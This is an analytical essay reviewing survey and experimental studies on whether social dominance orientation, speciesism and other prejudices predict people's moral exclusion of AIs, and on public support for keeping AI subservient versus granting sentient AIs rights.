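They reported each predictor's coefficient from the step at which it entered, adjusted for everything in that step and earlier ones but nothing added later. SDO's coefficient was therefore adjusted for demographics, politics, outlook and science-fiction fandom, but not for substratism, threat or emotion. If SDO leads people to see AI as a threat, and this leads them to exclude AIs, that effect would still count toward SDO's coefficient. The order of entry was therefore fairly favorable to finding an effect of SDO, except that political orientation entered early.

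Techno-animism, one of the less familiar predictors, is the belief that technological objects can have a soul, a life force or some degree of personhood. Scholars have linked it to Shinto beliefs and the building of humanlike robots in Japan. One of the three items used to measure it is "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable."

The table gives standardized coefficients (β). Those in bold stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. A positive coefficient in the last column means more exclusion.

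| Predictor | Future mind perception | Moral expansiveness | Moral exclusion of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDO | −.10 | −.02 | .02 |
| Science-fiction fan identity | **.30** | .07 | **−.36** |
| Techno-animism | **.28** | .02 | **−.38** |
| Global citizenship | .16 | **.23** | −.16 |
| Human-centric norms among friends and family | −.03 | −.09 | **.15** |
| Substratism | **−.30** | −.18 | **.48** |
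| Perceived overlap between humans and AIs | **.18** | .00 | **−.15** |
| Realistic threat (to jobs, resources or safety) | −.10 | .02 | .06 |
| Positive emotions toward AIs | **.19** | .08 | **−.29** |

Some of the large coefficients partly reflect overlap between the predictor and the outcome. Agreeing that "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" comes close to saying that one excludes AIs from moral consideration, so the .48 for substratism comes partly from asking the same question in two ways. Positive emotion has this problem to a lesser degree, because its index includes respect and compassion.

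In 2021, science-fiction fandom predicted whether someone would deny fairness to robots much better than SDO did. Fandom is the fairest comparison for SDO because it entered at the same step, with the same controls, and an item such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" doesn't mention minds or morals. Based on the published test statistics, fandom accounted for about 7.5% of the variation in future mind perception and 11% of the variation in moral exclusion left unexplained by the other predictors entered by that step. SDO accounted for about 0.6% and less than 0.1%, respectively.

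Perceived threat predicted moral consideration little better than SDO did. Pauketat and Anthis also tested whether moral consideration was highest at moderate levels of threat. They found some curved relationships for threats to human identity and none for realistic threat. But the identity-threat measure had low reliability (alpha = .50), so its results are hard to interpret.

### How large an effect could the survey have missed?

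The published 95% intervals for SDO, converted from raw points to β, run from about −.25 to .04 for future mind perception, −.18 to .14 for moral expansiveness and −.12 to .17 for moral exclusion. So a strong link between SDO and exclusion is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. A modest link with mind perception is quite possible, since most of that interval is negative, the direction the researchers predicted.

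Pauketat and Anthis chose the sample size to detect a small-to-medium effect for the whole set of predictors. The survey was less sensitive to the effect of a single predictor. Going by the standard errors, the true β for SDO would have had to be about .2 to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

People high in SDO had moral circles that were little or no narrower than other people's (−.02), even though the 12 entities included a refugee, a person of a different religion, a chimpanzee and a chicken. This is surprising because earlier studies found that people high in SDO are colder toward human outgroups and more speciesist, which should narrow their moral circles whatever they think of robots. Perhaps the survey was poor at detecting SDO's effects in general, in which case its null results for AIs are weaker evidence.

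There is a more innocent explanation, which I find more convincing in part because of how the score works.

The score adds up how close a person places each of the 12 entities, so it measures their average warmth towards the entities more than how they rank them. Someone who places neighbours and refugees equally far away gets a low score without ranking one above the other. The gap between where a person places the neighbour and the refugee would better measure a preference for hierarchy.

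### The correlation between SDO and substratism

SDO correlated .16 with substratism, without controls, so the two attitudes share less than 3% of their variation. Out of 100 people in the upper half on SDO, about 55 would also be in the upper half on substratism, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

With 283 people, the 95% interval for the correlation of .16 runs from about .04 to .27, so people high in SDO probably do tend to be slightly more substratist. The whole interval lies below the .42 that Caviola and colleagues found between SDO and speciesism, and a gap that large between samples of this size would rarely arise by chance. But sampling error alone could explain the difference between .16 and the .27 that the Belgrade study found for speciesism.

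Noisy measurement might account for some of the weakness. With alphas of .84 for SDO and .89 for substratism, the corrected correlation is

.16 / √(.84 × .89) = .16 / .865 ≈ .19

Both scales were reliable enough that noise explains very little of the weakness. The corrected figure still amounts to under 4% of shared variation.

Pauketat and Anthis suggest that the low correlation may mean SDO is psychologically separate from substratism, or prejudice based on what a being is made of. This is a reasonable reading, but their survey did not measure speciesism, the comparison that would test it best. We therefore can't tell whether SDO would have correlated .40 with speciesism in the same 283 people. If that correlation had been only .20, the low figure for substratism would more likely reflect the sample than anything specific to machines.

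### Few respondents were high in SDO

SDO scores averaged 2.26 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.27. A person one standard deviation above average scored about 3.5, still on the egalitarian side of the midpoint. Pauketat and Anthis mention the low scores alongside the weak correlation.

Low scores can shrink a correlation through range restriction. Height predicts success at basketball fairly well in the general population, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. What matters is the spread of scores, however, rather than the average. If the relationship is a straight line, a standard formula estimates what the correlation would be in a more varied population:

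corrected r = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here u is the population's standard deviation divided by the sample's. If the standard deviation of the general public's SDO scores were 1.5 times this sample's, or about 1.9, .16 would become .24. Reaching .42 would require a standard deviation of about 3.6, but the largest possible on this scale is 3, which would occur if half the population scored 1 and the other half scored 7.

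Assuming a generous spread of 1.9 and correcting for unreliability raises the link to roughly .27. That only matches the lowest published figure for speciesism, which has not been adjusted in either way.

Dhont and colleagues' survey of Canadian students is also evidence against this objection. The students had a lower average SDO score (2.11) and a smaller spread (1.02), but SDO still correlated .56 with speciesism, so low SDO scores don't prevent a strong correlation.

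In *We, Them, and It*, Weiß, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) compared how the same people treated humans and machines. The 95 participants decided how much money to give to several recipients in a dictator game, where the recipient has no say. Most participants were young, 91% were women, and their SDO scores varied little (a standard deviation of 0.83). People higher in SDO offered less to a person of equal status (r = −.40), but their offers to an AI were only weakly related to SDO (r = −.13). The two correlations differed significantly (p = .018).

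This gives weak support to the idea of a separation. In the main statistical model, the difference in SDO's effect between humans and the AI was not significant (p = .16), and Weiß and colleagues describe the study as a pilot. They also point out that it makes no sense to give an AI money. A low offer may therefore show nothing about whether a person thinks AIs matter morally.

No formula can correct for a nonlinear relationship between SDO and views of AI. SDO may make no difference among egalitarians and start to matter only among people who openly want some groups to dominate others. The 2021 sample had too few such people to test this.

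### Four SDO items

To keep the survey short, Pauketat and Anthis used four SDO items, including "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody." Two of the four were reversed. The items had an alpha of .84, which means they correlated about .57 with one another on average, more than twice the figure for the original 14-item scale. The short scale was reliable, but four items this similar probably cover less of the concept than the original scale does.

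The loss of detail matters most for the difference between the two parts of SDO, dominance and anti-egalitarianism. Suppose that the dominance part correlated .30 with substratism, that anti-egalitarianism correlated zero with it, and that the two parts correlated .60 with each other. A total score that weighted them equally would then correlate

(.30 + 0) / √(2 + 2 × .60) ≈ .17

with substratism, almost exactly what the survey found. These numbers are invented, but they show that a weak overall correlation can hide a moderate one for the part of SDO that the critics of AI control care about. The 16-item scale of Ho and colleagues could settle this, and it would be cheap to include.

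### Political orientation entered first

People high in SDO tend to be more conservative. Political orientation entered the regression two steps before SDO, so the analysis attributed any variation that both could explain to political orientation. If a preference for hierarchy is one reason people become conservative, this order understates SDO's effect.

Political orientation barely predicted two of the three main outcomes, with a β of −.01 for future mind perception and −.02 for moral expansiveness. For moral exclusion, β was .17, so more conservative respondents excluded AIs somewhat more, although this fell just short of significance after correction (p = .055).

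One can work backwards to see what SDO's link with exclusion might have been without politics in the model. Take .17 as the correlation between politics and exclusion, and suppose that SDO and politics correlate .50. Ignoring the other controls, SDO's own correlation with exclusion would be

.02 × (1 − .50²) + .50 × .17 ≈ .10

A closer tie between SDO and politics would raise this figure, but never above .17. The objection is therefore only partly right. Controlling for politics may have removed most of SDO's link with exclusion, but that link was small to begin with. The objection also can't explain SDO's weak correlation with substratism, which had no controls.

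Later data suggest a real but small political difference. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that right-wing respondents, among both AI researchers and the public, were less supportive of protecting the welfare of AI systems that have subjective experience. The association between political orientation and support for legal protections was slight.

### How far can a Prolific sample mislead?

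The 2024 AIMS comparison of Prolific and Ipsos samples gives some idea of the error to expect. Pauketat and colleagues found these averages before weighting:

| Index | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| AI moral concern | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AIs | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 |
| Activism for sentient AIs | 3.81 | 3.58 |
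| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 |

The gap in moral concern is the largest. Judging by the test statistics, it is a little under half a standard deviation, while the other gaps are between about 0.14 and 0.22 standard deviations. An estimate of how many Americans exclude AIs from moral concern based on the 2021 survey could therefore be quite inaccurate, and would probably be too high.

Reweighting the sample wouldn't help much, because demographic differences, including politics and experience with AI, explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern between the Prolific and national samples. Based on demographics, the Prolific respondents should have seen more mind in AIs than the national sample did, but they saw less. The difference must come from something else about people who take surveys on Prolific, which the researchers did not measure.

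If everyone on Prolific rated AIs half a point lower than similar people elsewhere, the average rating would be lower, but the correlation between SDO and the ratings would be the same. But the correlation can be distorted if joining Prolific depends on both attitudes. If the platform has too few people who are both high in SDO and hostile to AIs, its samples will understate the link. Pauketat and colleagues compared only averages and did not measure SDO, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

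The 2024 Prolific respondents were more liberal on average than the 2024 national sample, but their politics varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.22 on a five-point scale against 1.07. In the 2021 survey the standard deviation was 1.70 on a seven-point scale, which is about as wide, relative to the length of the scale, as in the national sample. This gives some reassurance that neither group was politically narrow, though the 2021 respondents were younger than the public and more often women.

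### Later studies

No later study appears to have retested whether SDO predicts moral consideration of AIs. The Sentience Institute carried over techno-animism and substratism, but not SDO, into its national AIMS survey as two-item indices. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis) used the 2021 and 2023 waves and found that techno-animism and political orientation also predict what people expect of future AI. This extends part of the earlier work to national samples. The eight-item substratism scale published in 2026 would allow a better test of SDO than the six items of 2021.

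In the closest recent study, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) measured social dominance orientation (SDO) and attitudes to ChatGPT among 472 people in Serbia. Men higher in SDO had more negative attitudes to ChatGPT, while women higher in SDO had more positive ones. But disliking a chatbot is different from denying it moral consideration, and many people find ChatGPT useful without thinking it can be wronged.

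If SDO also worked in opposite directions for men and women in the American survey, the two effects would partly cancel in a mixed sample and leave a coefficient near zero. Pauketat and Anthis controlled for gender, which adjusts for average differences between men and women but doesn't show whether SDO works differently in the two groups. Their data are public, so someone could check this without a new survey. Jovančević and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as evidence that SDO helps to explain people's opinions of AI, which is more than the paper's main results support.

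## Is bias against AIs part of the same family as speciesism and racism?

Bias against AIs seems to be at most weakly related to speciesism and racism. When psychologists built a full scale to measure this bias, which they call substratism, it had little or no correlation with other prejudices. Yet people who care more about animals also tend to care more about AIs, as one would expect if both attitudes had the same source. The two findings are compatible because a person can care a good deal about AIs and still be biased against them.

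Psychologists talk about a family of prejudices because people who dislike one minority tend to dislike others too. Speciesism belongs to this family, since it correlates with both sexism and racism. If substratism (bias against AIs) belonged to it as well, someone's low opinion of machines would be some evidence of how they see immigrants or women. If it doesn't, one step in the critics' argument against AI control fails.

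### The eight-item scale

For *Substratism*, psychologists ran five preregistered studies with 2,129 people in total. They began with a large pool of statements about AIs and found that people's answers varied along a single dimension, from low to high bias, whereas statements about animals had split into two clusters. The psychologists then cut the pool to eight statements.

Picking the best eight items from a large pool can produce a scale that works only in the sample used to pick them. The team therefore checked whether the items still measured a single dimension in two new samples, and also measured other attitudes. Substratism correlated with some beliefs and behaviours concerning AI, such as how threatening people found AI and how much they interacted with it. Its correlations with other prejudices, and with the underlying causes of those prejudices, were weak or absent. In the 2021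 survey, a shorter substratism measure also correlated only weakly with SDO (.16).

In the last two studies, substratism scores predicted whether people put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and in donations to charity. They also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. The scale's lack of correlation with prejudice is therefore unlikely to be because it measures very little.

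People who say AIs count for less will, unsurprisingly, save a human before an AI. Their preference for animals over AIs is more informative, because a view that only put humans first would give no reason to prefer a pig to an AI. People high in substratism seem to draw the line between living things and machines, with pigs on the same side as humans. A devoted animal lover can draw the line there too, which helps to explain why substratism and speciesism aren't more strongly correlated.

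The dilemmas don't show, however, whether people draw the line there out of prejudice or because they believe that AIs can't feel.

The prejudices in this family are also only loosely related. In the pooled studies of Dhont and colleagues, speciesism correlated only .24 with ethnic prejudice. If substratism's weak correlations turned out to be around .15, substratism would differ from speciesism more in degree than in kind.

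### Concern for animals and concern for AIs

In the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues asked about animals, the environment and sentient AIs in nearly identical words. Respondents rated whether each deserves to be included in the moral circle, and whether its welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world today. People who gave more consideration to animals and the environment also tended to give more to AIs. The researchers suggest that moral concern may spill over from one kind of being to another, which would be a sign that the moral circle is widening in general.

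Vegans also showed more moral consideration of AIs than other respondents with similar demographics. Veganism usually involves a sense of obligation to animals but doesn't require a view about AIs, so this seems to reflect a general readiness to extend concern. However, only a few percent of Americans are vegan, so the result probably depends on a few dozen of the 1,232 respondents.

Still, only 48% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle, and average agreement was much higher for animals and for the environment. Whether people were judging AIs, animals or the environment accounted for 24% of the variation in the moral-circle answers and about a third in the welfare answers. A gap in averages is compatible with a positive correlation, just as fathers are much taller than their five-year-old sons but taller fathers still tend to have taller sons.

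Pauketat and Anthis's survey of 283 Americans suggests that the general readiness to extend moral concern is real but small. The breadth of people's moral circles correlated .30 with support for policies that protect AIs, .24 with willingness to campaign for AI rights, and .08 with how much mind they saw in current AIs. These figures may be too high, because the 12 entities in the breadth measure included a robot and an AI.

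The factor analysis grouped the chimpanzee and the chicken with the neighbour, the refugee and the murderer. It grouped the robot and the AI with the apple tree, and these two were also associated with the questions about fairness and rights for AIs. So people who placed a chicken close to the centre of their concern tended to place a refugee there too, but those placements were a poor guide to where they placed a robot.

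The two kinds of concern also relate differently to age. When Pauketat and Anthis asked whether future AIs' feelings will be worth the same as human feelings, respondents aged 18 to 25 averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale and those aged 58 to 76 averaged 1.8, but the breadth of their moral circles did not differ significantly. The oldest group had only 22 people, so a modest difference in breadth could have gone unnoticed.

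This survey did not clearly reproduce the finding on diet. People who restricted their diets gave AIs slightly more consideration on all three main outcomes, but the coefficients were small (β between .04 and .08 in absolute value) and none was significant. The survey compared meat-eaters with everyone who had a dietary restriction, a broader group than vegans.

### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever the statements say, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. In the AIMS survey, agreeing with any of the parallel statements about animals, the environment and AIs counted as more concern, so people with this bias would seem to care about all three. Pauketat and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

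The distortion is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each score is the sum of a real attitude and a habit of agreeing, and the attitudes to animals and AIs are unrelated. The correlation between the two scores will then equal the share of their variance that comes from the habit. If the habit accounts for 15% of the variance in each, they will correlate at .15.

Both surveys contain signs of such a habit. Pauketat and Anthis measured AI rights activism with six items, three of which concerned protecting people from AIs, such as signing a petition against harmful behaviour by robots. Contrary to their expectations, people who were more willing to campaign for robots were also somewhat more willing to campaign against them, and the researchers dropped the three items. They suspected that the wording had confused people. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey items regardless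 of their content, would have the same effect, and so would a general willingness to sign petitions.

In the AIMS survey, respondents who agreed that most people important to them think AIs cannot have feelings showed more moral concern for AIs and more caution about developing sentient ones. Pauketat and colleagues found this hard to interpret and pointed to the weakness of single-item measures. A tendency to pick answers at the high end of the scale would explain both results.

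Other results from the same survey suggest that the habit of agreeing with statements is not very strong. The caution items are also statements to agree with, but caution was uncorrelated with moral consideration of sentient AIs. A strong habit of agreeing should have produced a positive correlation, unless the real attitudes were opposed and cancelled it out. The survey's index of moral concern for particular AIs, such as companion robots and video game characters, asks how much concern one should show instead of presenting statements to agree with, and it too was positively correlated with concern for animals. The finding on vegans is even harder to explain by acquiescence, since people reported what they eat. However, a few careless respondents may have ticked "vegan" and then agreed with everything, and in a group this small they would affect the result.

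Acquiescence weakens the evidence for a common source, but if anything it strengthens the contrary evidence from the 2026 scale. Someone who tends to agree with statements may agree that AIs count for less and also agree with hostile statements about other groups, and so score high on both prejudices. Except where reversed items balance the scales, this habit should have made substratism look more closely related to other prejudices than it is, yet the researchers found little or no relation.

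### Why concern and bias can behave differently

Concern is how much a person cares about a being, and bias is how much less they care about it than about others, for a reason that shouldn't matter. Someone who cares a lot about people and animals may care more about AIs than a misanthrope does and also put AIs much further below humans, because the misanthrope cares little about anyone.

A small model shows how this could produce both findings. Let W be a person's general warmth, A the amount they take off for animals, and M the amount they take off for machines:

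concern for humans = W

concern for animals = W − A

concern for AIs = W − M

Suppose that W, bias against animals (A) and bias against AIs (M) are uncorrelated across people, and that A and M each have four times the variance of W. Concern for animals and concern for AIs will then correlate at 1 / (1 + 4) = .20 because both contain W, even though the two biases are uncorrelated.

The AIMS items mostly measure concern, so they reflect people's warmth. Substratism and speciesism scales ask people to compare other beings with humans, so warmth largely stops affecting the scores. On this account, warm people are kinder to both pigs and robots, but the tendency to value machines less than humans has its own causes. The tendency to value animals less than humans does seem to share a cause with racism, since controlling for social dominance orientation (SDO) removes most of the correlation between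 speciesism and racism.

The published results fit this model, but the studies weren't designed to test it. Researchers could test it directly by asking the same people to rate their concern for humans, animals and AIs on one scale, then correlating the human-animal gap with the human-AI gap.

### Robots that pass for human

In contrast to the correlational findings, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* that bias against robots closely resembles speciesism. They first interviewed people about imaginary robots indistinguishable from humans in every way. Most people still preferred humans. Many eventually gave biology as the reason, and said that robots lack things like a soul, consciousness or empathy.

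Six online experiments followed. In the first, the researchers showed participants photographs of people and told some participants that the person was an advanced humanoid robot. Participants rated how comfortable they would expect to feel dealing with the person, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 7.0 when they believed the person was human and 5.7 when they believed it was a robot. Photographs of real humanoid robots, which look slightly unnatural, averaged 4.3.

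In the third experiment, 201 people rated an employee in a health shop, again with the same photograph. Participants in the robot condition read that such robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". They still rated the robot at 1.7 out of 10 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.0 for the human. The less participants saw the employee as a living organism, the lower they rated it on these qualities.

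De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people do not judge such robots rationally. This goes further than the experiment supports. The description said the robots would look and move like humans, hold long conversations and do any job a human employee can do, but it did not mention feelings. A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that the robots are conscious, as many philosophers would. Most of the experiments also measured how people would feel about shopping somewhere or meeting someone, which is different from a moral judgement.

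None of the six experiments relates people's views of animals to the same people's views of robots. The fifth used the speciesism scale of Caviola and colleagues but replaced "animals" with "robots". Participants completed it two days before the main task. Among the 610 people analysed, those who scored above 4.4 out of 10 rated a shop with a robot employee 1.3 points lower than one with a human, while those who scored below 4.4 showed no significant difference. So people who say that robots count for less also prefer not to be served by one, but the experiment doesn't show whether people who say that animals count for less share that preference.

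The closest parallel with animals comes from the sixth experiment. Psychologists have found that people who like animals but eat them tend to play down the minds of the ones they eat. For example, they rate a kangaroo as less able to suffer when told it is a food animal. De Freitas and colleagues tested for the same effect with robots. All 519 participants in the analysis read about a robot physically and mentally indistinguishable from a human. One group also read that the robots work in radioactive mines, which kill them early, and another group read that they wear out naturally and eventually die. The ratings run from 0 to 100.

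| What participants read | Robot can understand harm | Moral concern for robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Robots wear out naturally | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Robots die early from mining work | 40.1 | 35.3 |

Participants saw less of a mind in the mining robots and cared less about them. The researchers explain this as a way to avoid feeling bad about using the robots. But their own estimates suggest that the change in perceived mind accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the drop in concern. A simpler explanation for the rest may be that a person might have to go into the radioactive mine if no robot does, so a participant could think the robot's death matters and still accept it.

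Even if the explanation is right and the same process produces bias against animals and robots, the same individuals need not be prone to both biases. Arsenal fans and Tottenham fans overrate their own teams for much the same reasons, yet being one makes a person less likely to be the other. De Freitas and colleagues could be right about how bias against robots works even if that bias has little or no correlation with speciesism, as in the 2026 studies.

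### Sharing out money

Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour rather than opinions in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*. Their 500 American participants saw dots flash on a screen and guessed whether there were more or fewer than a given number. They then allocated resources to another agent that had supposedly made the same guess or a different one. The researchers told half the participants that the other agent was human and the other half that it was an AI.

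People gave more to agents that had agreed with them. When the agent was an AI, the three measures of favouritism averaged between 1.3 and 3.5 on a scale from −12 to 12, where 0 means no favouritism. The estimated difference between discrimination against AIs and against humans was 0.05 (interval −0.52 to 0.61), so any real difference is likely to be small. The researchers had predicted more discrimination against AIs. People's trust in AI and attitudes to it were also unrelated to how they shared out the resources.

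This finding supports only limited conclusions. The scores measure how much people penalised disagreement, and each participant dealt only with humans or only with AIs. Nobody had to choose between giving money to a person and giving it to an AI, a choice that would show a preference for humans. The setting was also deliberately simple, with an anonymous partner, a trivial task and nothing at stake for the participant. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people may hardly have noticed that the agent was an AI.

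The experiment shows that people reward agreement from an AI about as much as agreement from a person. That would be surprising if they automatically treated every AI as a member of a hostile group.

### Low concern and the belief that AIs can't feel

Much of the low concern for AIs may come from the belief that they feel nothing. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 14 AIs and 12 other entities, including a rock, a river, an ant and an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of the 26, from 0 to 100, on four qualities:

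- agency, the ability to plan and exercise self-control
- experience, the ability to feel pain and pleasure
- moral agency, the ability to do right or wrong
- moral patiency, how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves

Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Jennie, a robot puppy, had the highest experience rating of any AI, at 17, far below the ant. Moral patiency ratings among the AIs ranged from 18 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 36 for Jennie, all also lower than the ant's. The rock was rated 12 and the adult human 95.

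These ratings can show whether AIs receive less concern than other things that people believe have the same amount of mind. The regression of Ladak and colleagues comes down to two equations:

patiency of a non-AI = 32.5 + 0.13 × agency + 0.43 × experience

patiency of an AI = 14.8 + 0.25 × agency + 0.52 × experience

When neither is perceived to have any mind, an AI gets about 18 points less concern than a non-AI. With agency and experience both at 50, the equations give 53 for the AI and 61 for the non-AI, a gap of about 7. The gap disappears when both ratings reach about 84, which is lower than participants rated an adult human. Taken literally, the equations imply that people would show as much concern for an AI as for a human if they believed it had a human mind.

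These estimates shouldn't be taken too literally, because participants rated no AI anywhere near that level on average, and the calculation extends the lines far beyond most of the data. The 18-point penalty also depends partly on which non-AIs were used for comparison. They include a river, which participants thought had almost no mind but deserved a lot of moral concern. Among things thought to have little mind, people seem to favour nature and living things, although the rock and the plate got less concern than any of the AIs.

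Among the AIs themselves, perceived agency and experience together accounted for only 18% of the variation in moral patiency. The four AIs with the highest average scores all have bodies: Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and a self-driving Tesla. Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a physical body may raise concern by itself.

Experiments give better evidence that beliefs about whether AIs can feel affect concern for them. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did, while describing it as autonomous raised perceived threat more. In the fourth experiment of De Freitas and colleagues,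 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who heard the argument that robots could be conscious were more comfortable with a robot in a shop (5.1 against 3.9 out of 10) and more interested in one as a companion (3.5 against 1.9).

People who believe that AIs can't feel can score higher on substratism without being prejudiced, and this belief is common about today's systems. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* that only 10% of Americans thought ChatGPT was sentient. Racists also hold false beliefs about other people, but they rarely doubt that those people can feel pain at all. This difference could by itself keep the correlation between substratism and racism low.

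The belief doesn't explain everything, though. The AIMS statement on the moral circle specifies *sentient* AIs, and fewer than half of respondents agreed with it. In the same survey, Pauketat and colleagues found that 68% thought it wrong to physically damage sentient AIs without their consent, but only 37% supported granting them legal rights. Some respondents may have ignored the word "sentient" because they think such a machine is impossible. Others seem to have accepted that an AI could feel but still ranked it low, as many people do with farm animals.

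Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes a future in which most people believe that AIs are sentient but grant them few rights or none. He also expects that companies, politicians and consumers will have a motive to deny AI sentience if admitting it is expensive. In that future, the belief that machines feel nothing could no longer explain most of the low concern for AIs. The remaining lack of concern would look much more like speciesism, and it might start to correlate with SDO and racism in a way that substratism does not now. Researchers could look for early signs of this in existing samples by checking whether substratism and speciesism are more closely related among the minority who already think that AIs can feel.

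## Who wants AI kept subservient, and do they also oppose AI rights?

Most Americans think AI should be subservient to humans, including many who think AIs that can feel should have legal rights. Older people, conservatives and people who see AI as a threat are more likely to want AI subservient. Fear of AI explains support for regulation better than a wish to dominate does. The evidence on subservience is weaker because it rests on a single survey statement that most people agree with.

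### How many people agree

The table shows how many respondents agreed with five statements in the first two main waves of the AIMS survey, leaving out people with no opinion.

| Statement | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 76% | 85% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect | 75% | 71% |
| I support a global ban on developing sentience in AIs | 58% | 62% |
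| Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want | 49% | 54% |
| I support granting legal rights to sentient AIs | 37% | 38% |

Agreement with subservience rose by almost nine points, more than twice the margin of error for a change between two samples of this size. Anthis and colleagues report a p-value of .006. That would be convincing for a single planned test, but Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indexes across the two waves, and with that many comparisons some will look significant by chance. Only nine changes remained significant after they corrected for this. The usual correction would put the cutoff at a p-value of about .005, so the rise in agreement with subservience probably just missed it.

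Support for a ban on sentient AI kept rising in the main samples, and Pauketat and colleagues put it at 66% in late 2024. In the 2023 supplement, which began just after that year's main wave, support was 70%, eight points higher than in the main wave. That gap is as large as the whole rise from 2021 to 2024. The supplement's respondents also answered many questions about AI safety and human extinction, which may have made a ban seem more attractive.

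Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had expected much less support for both the ban and legal rights in 2021, according to the Sentience Institute. They may have assumed that people who want to stop sentient AI and people who want to protect it are two fairly small, opposing groups.

Support for AIs drops as survey statements become more demanding. In 2021, three quarters of respondents favoured respect for AIs and 37% favoured legal rights for them, but only a quarter thought that AI welfare was among the most important social issues. Pauketat and colleagues also found little willingness to join a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs.

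### Do people who want subservience reject respect and rights?

In 2021, 76% of respondents endorsed subservience and 75% endorsed respect for sentient AIs. At most 25% could have endorsed subservience but not respect, so at least 51% endorsed both. That is at least two thirds of those who wanted AIs to be subservient.

This calculation assumes that the percentages would be the same among people with an opinion on both statements. About one person in seven had no opinion on subservience, and a similar share had none on a typical item about the treatment of AIs, so the true minimum could be somewhat lower.

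In 2023, 62% of those with an opinion opposed legal rights for sentient AIs. By the same method as above, the share opposing rights among people who endorsed subservience must have been between 55% and 73%. Wanting AI to be subservient is therefore a weak predictor of opposing AI rights.

Most supporters of AI rights also endorsed subservience. In 2023, 38% of respondents supported legal rights and only 15% rejected subservience. Even if everyone who rejected subservience supported rights, at least about 60% of rights supporters must also have endorsed subservience.

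There is nothing contradictory in this combination, since a duty to obey is compatible with having rights, as it is for soldiers.

Some respondents may also have been thinking of two different kinds of machine, because the subservience statement leaves out the word "sentient". A respondent could endorse both statements because they want today's software to obey but think a future machine with feelings would deserve better. That person may not want the future machine to be subservient at all, but the survey can't separate them from someone who thinks even a sentient AI should obey.

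In 2023, 85% of respondents endorsed subservience but only 54% endorsed using artificial beings at will, so at least 30% accepted the first statement but not the second. The small majority who endorsed use at will accepted something close to what critics of AI control describe. However, that statement doesn't specify sentient machines either, and some people may have read it as a statement about property.

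### Who endorses subservience?

Anthis and colleagues used regression to see which characteristics predicted agreement with the subservience statement. Older people agreed more (standardized coefficient β of about .15 to .17), as did more conservative people (β of about .11). Both effects are necessarily small because large majorities of nearly every group agree.

The political difference allows a rough estimate of SDO's correlation with support for subservience. If SDO correlates .50 with conservatism and is the only reason conservatives endorse subservience more than liberals, its correlation with that support would be about .11 / .50, or .22. The correlation could be higher, since SDO could also affect support for subservience in ways unrelated to politics, but the small political difference is no sign of a strong link.

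Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw AIs as more threatening were also more likely to endorse subservience and scored higher on the caution index, which covers bans on sentient AI and altered humans. In 2021, 51% of respondents thought AIs may harm them personally, and about two thirds thought AIs may harm other Americans or future generations.

The obvious explanation is that people want to control what they fear. A person who thinks AI could harm their grandchildren has good reason to want AI that follows orders. But wanting obedient AI could also make people more afraid of it. Someone who believes machines exist to serve people may be alarmed by the thought of a disobedient machine, and so rate AI as more harmful.

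Acquiescence bias may also account for some of the correlation, since the threat and subservience items are all agree-or-disagree statements and none is reverse-worded. In the 2023 supplement, the Sentience Institute reports that 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, but consistent answers would add up to no more than 100%. So the wording affects some answers, though far too few to explain why 85% endorse subservience.

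### Is there a trade-off between caution and moral concern?

In 2021, caution about AI, measured by support for bans, was uncorrelated with moral consideration of sentient AIs. This counts against the idea that people want to restrict AI out of contempt for it, because contempt should leave those who favour bans with less moral concern for AIs.

The correlation may be zero because some people support the ban out of hostility to sentient machines while others want to spare such machines suffering, and the two groups cancel out. It may also be zero because most supporters are worried about humans and don't consider what AIs are owed. Support for the ban on developing sentience was higher than support for a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent, which suggests that protecting AIs was not the main motive for most people.

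Pauketat and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a future world in which sentient AIs are widespread. More cautious respondents tended to think AI welfare would be a less important social issue in that world, and advocacy for AI rights less necessary. The researchers suggest that caution now may go with less concern for future AIs.

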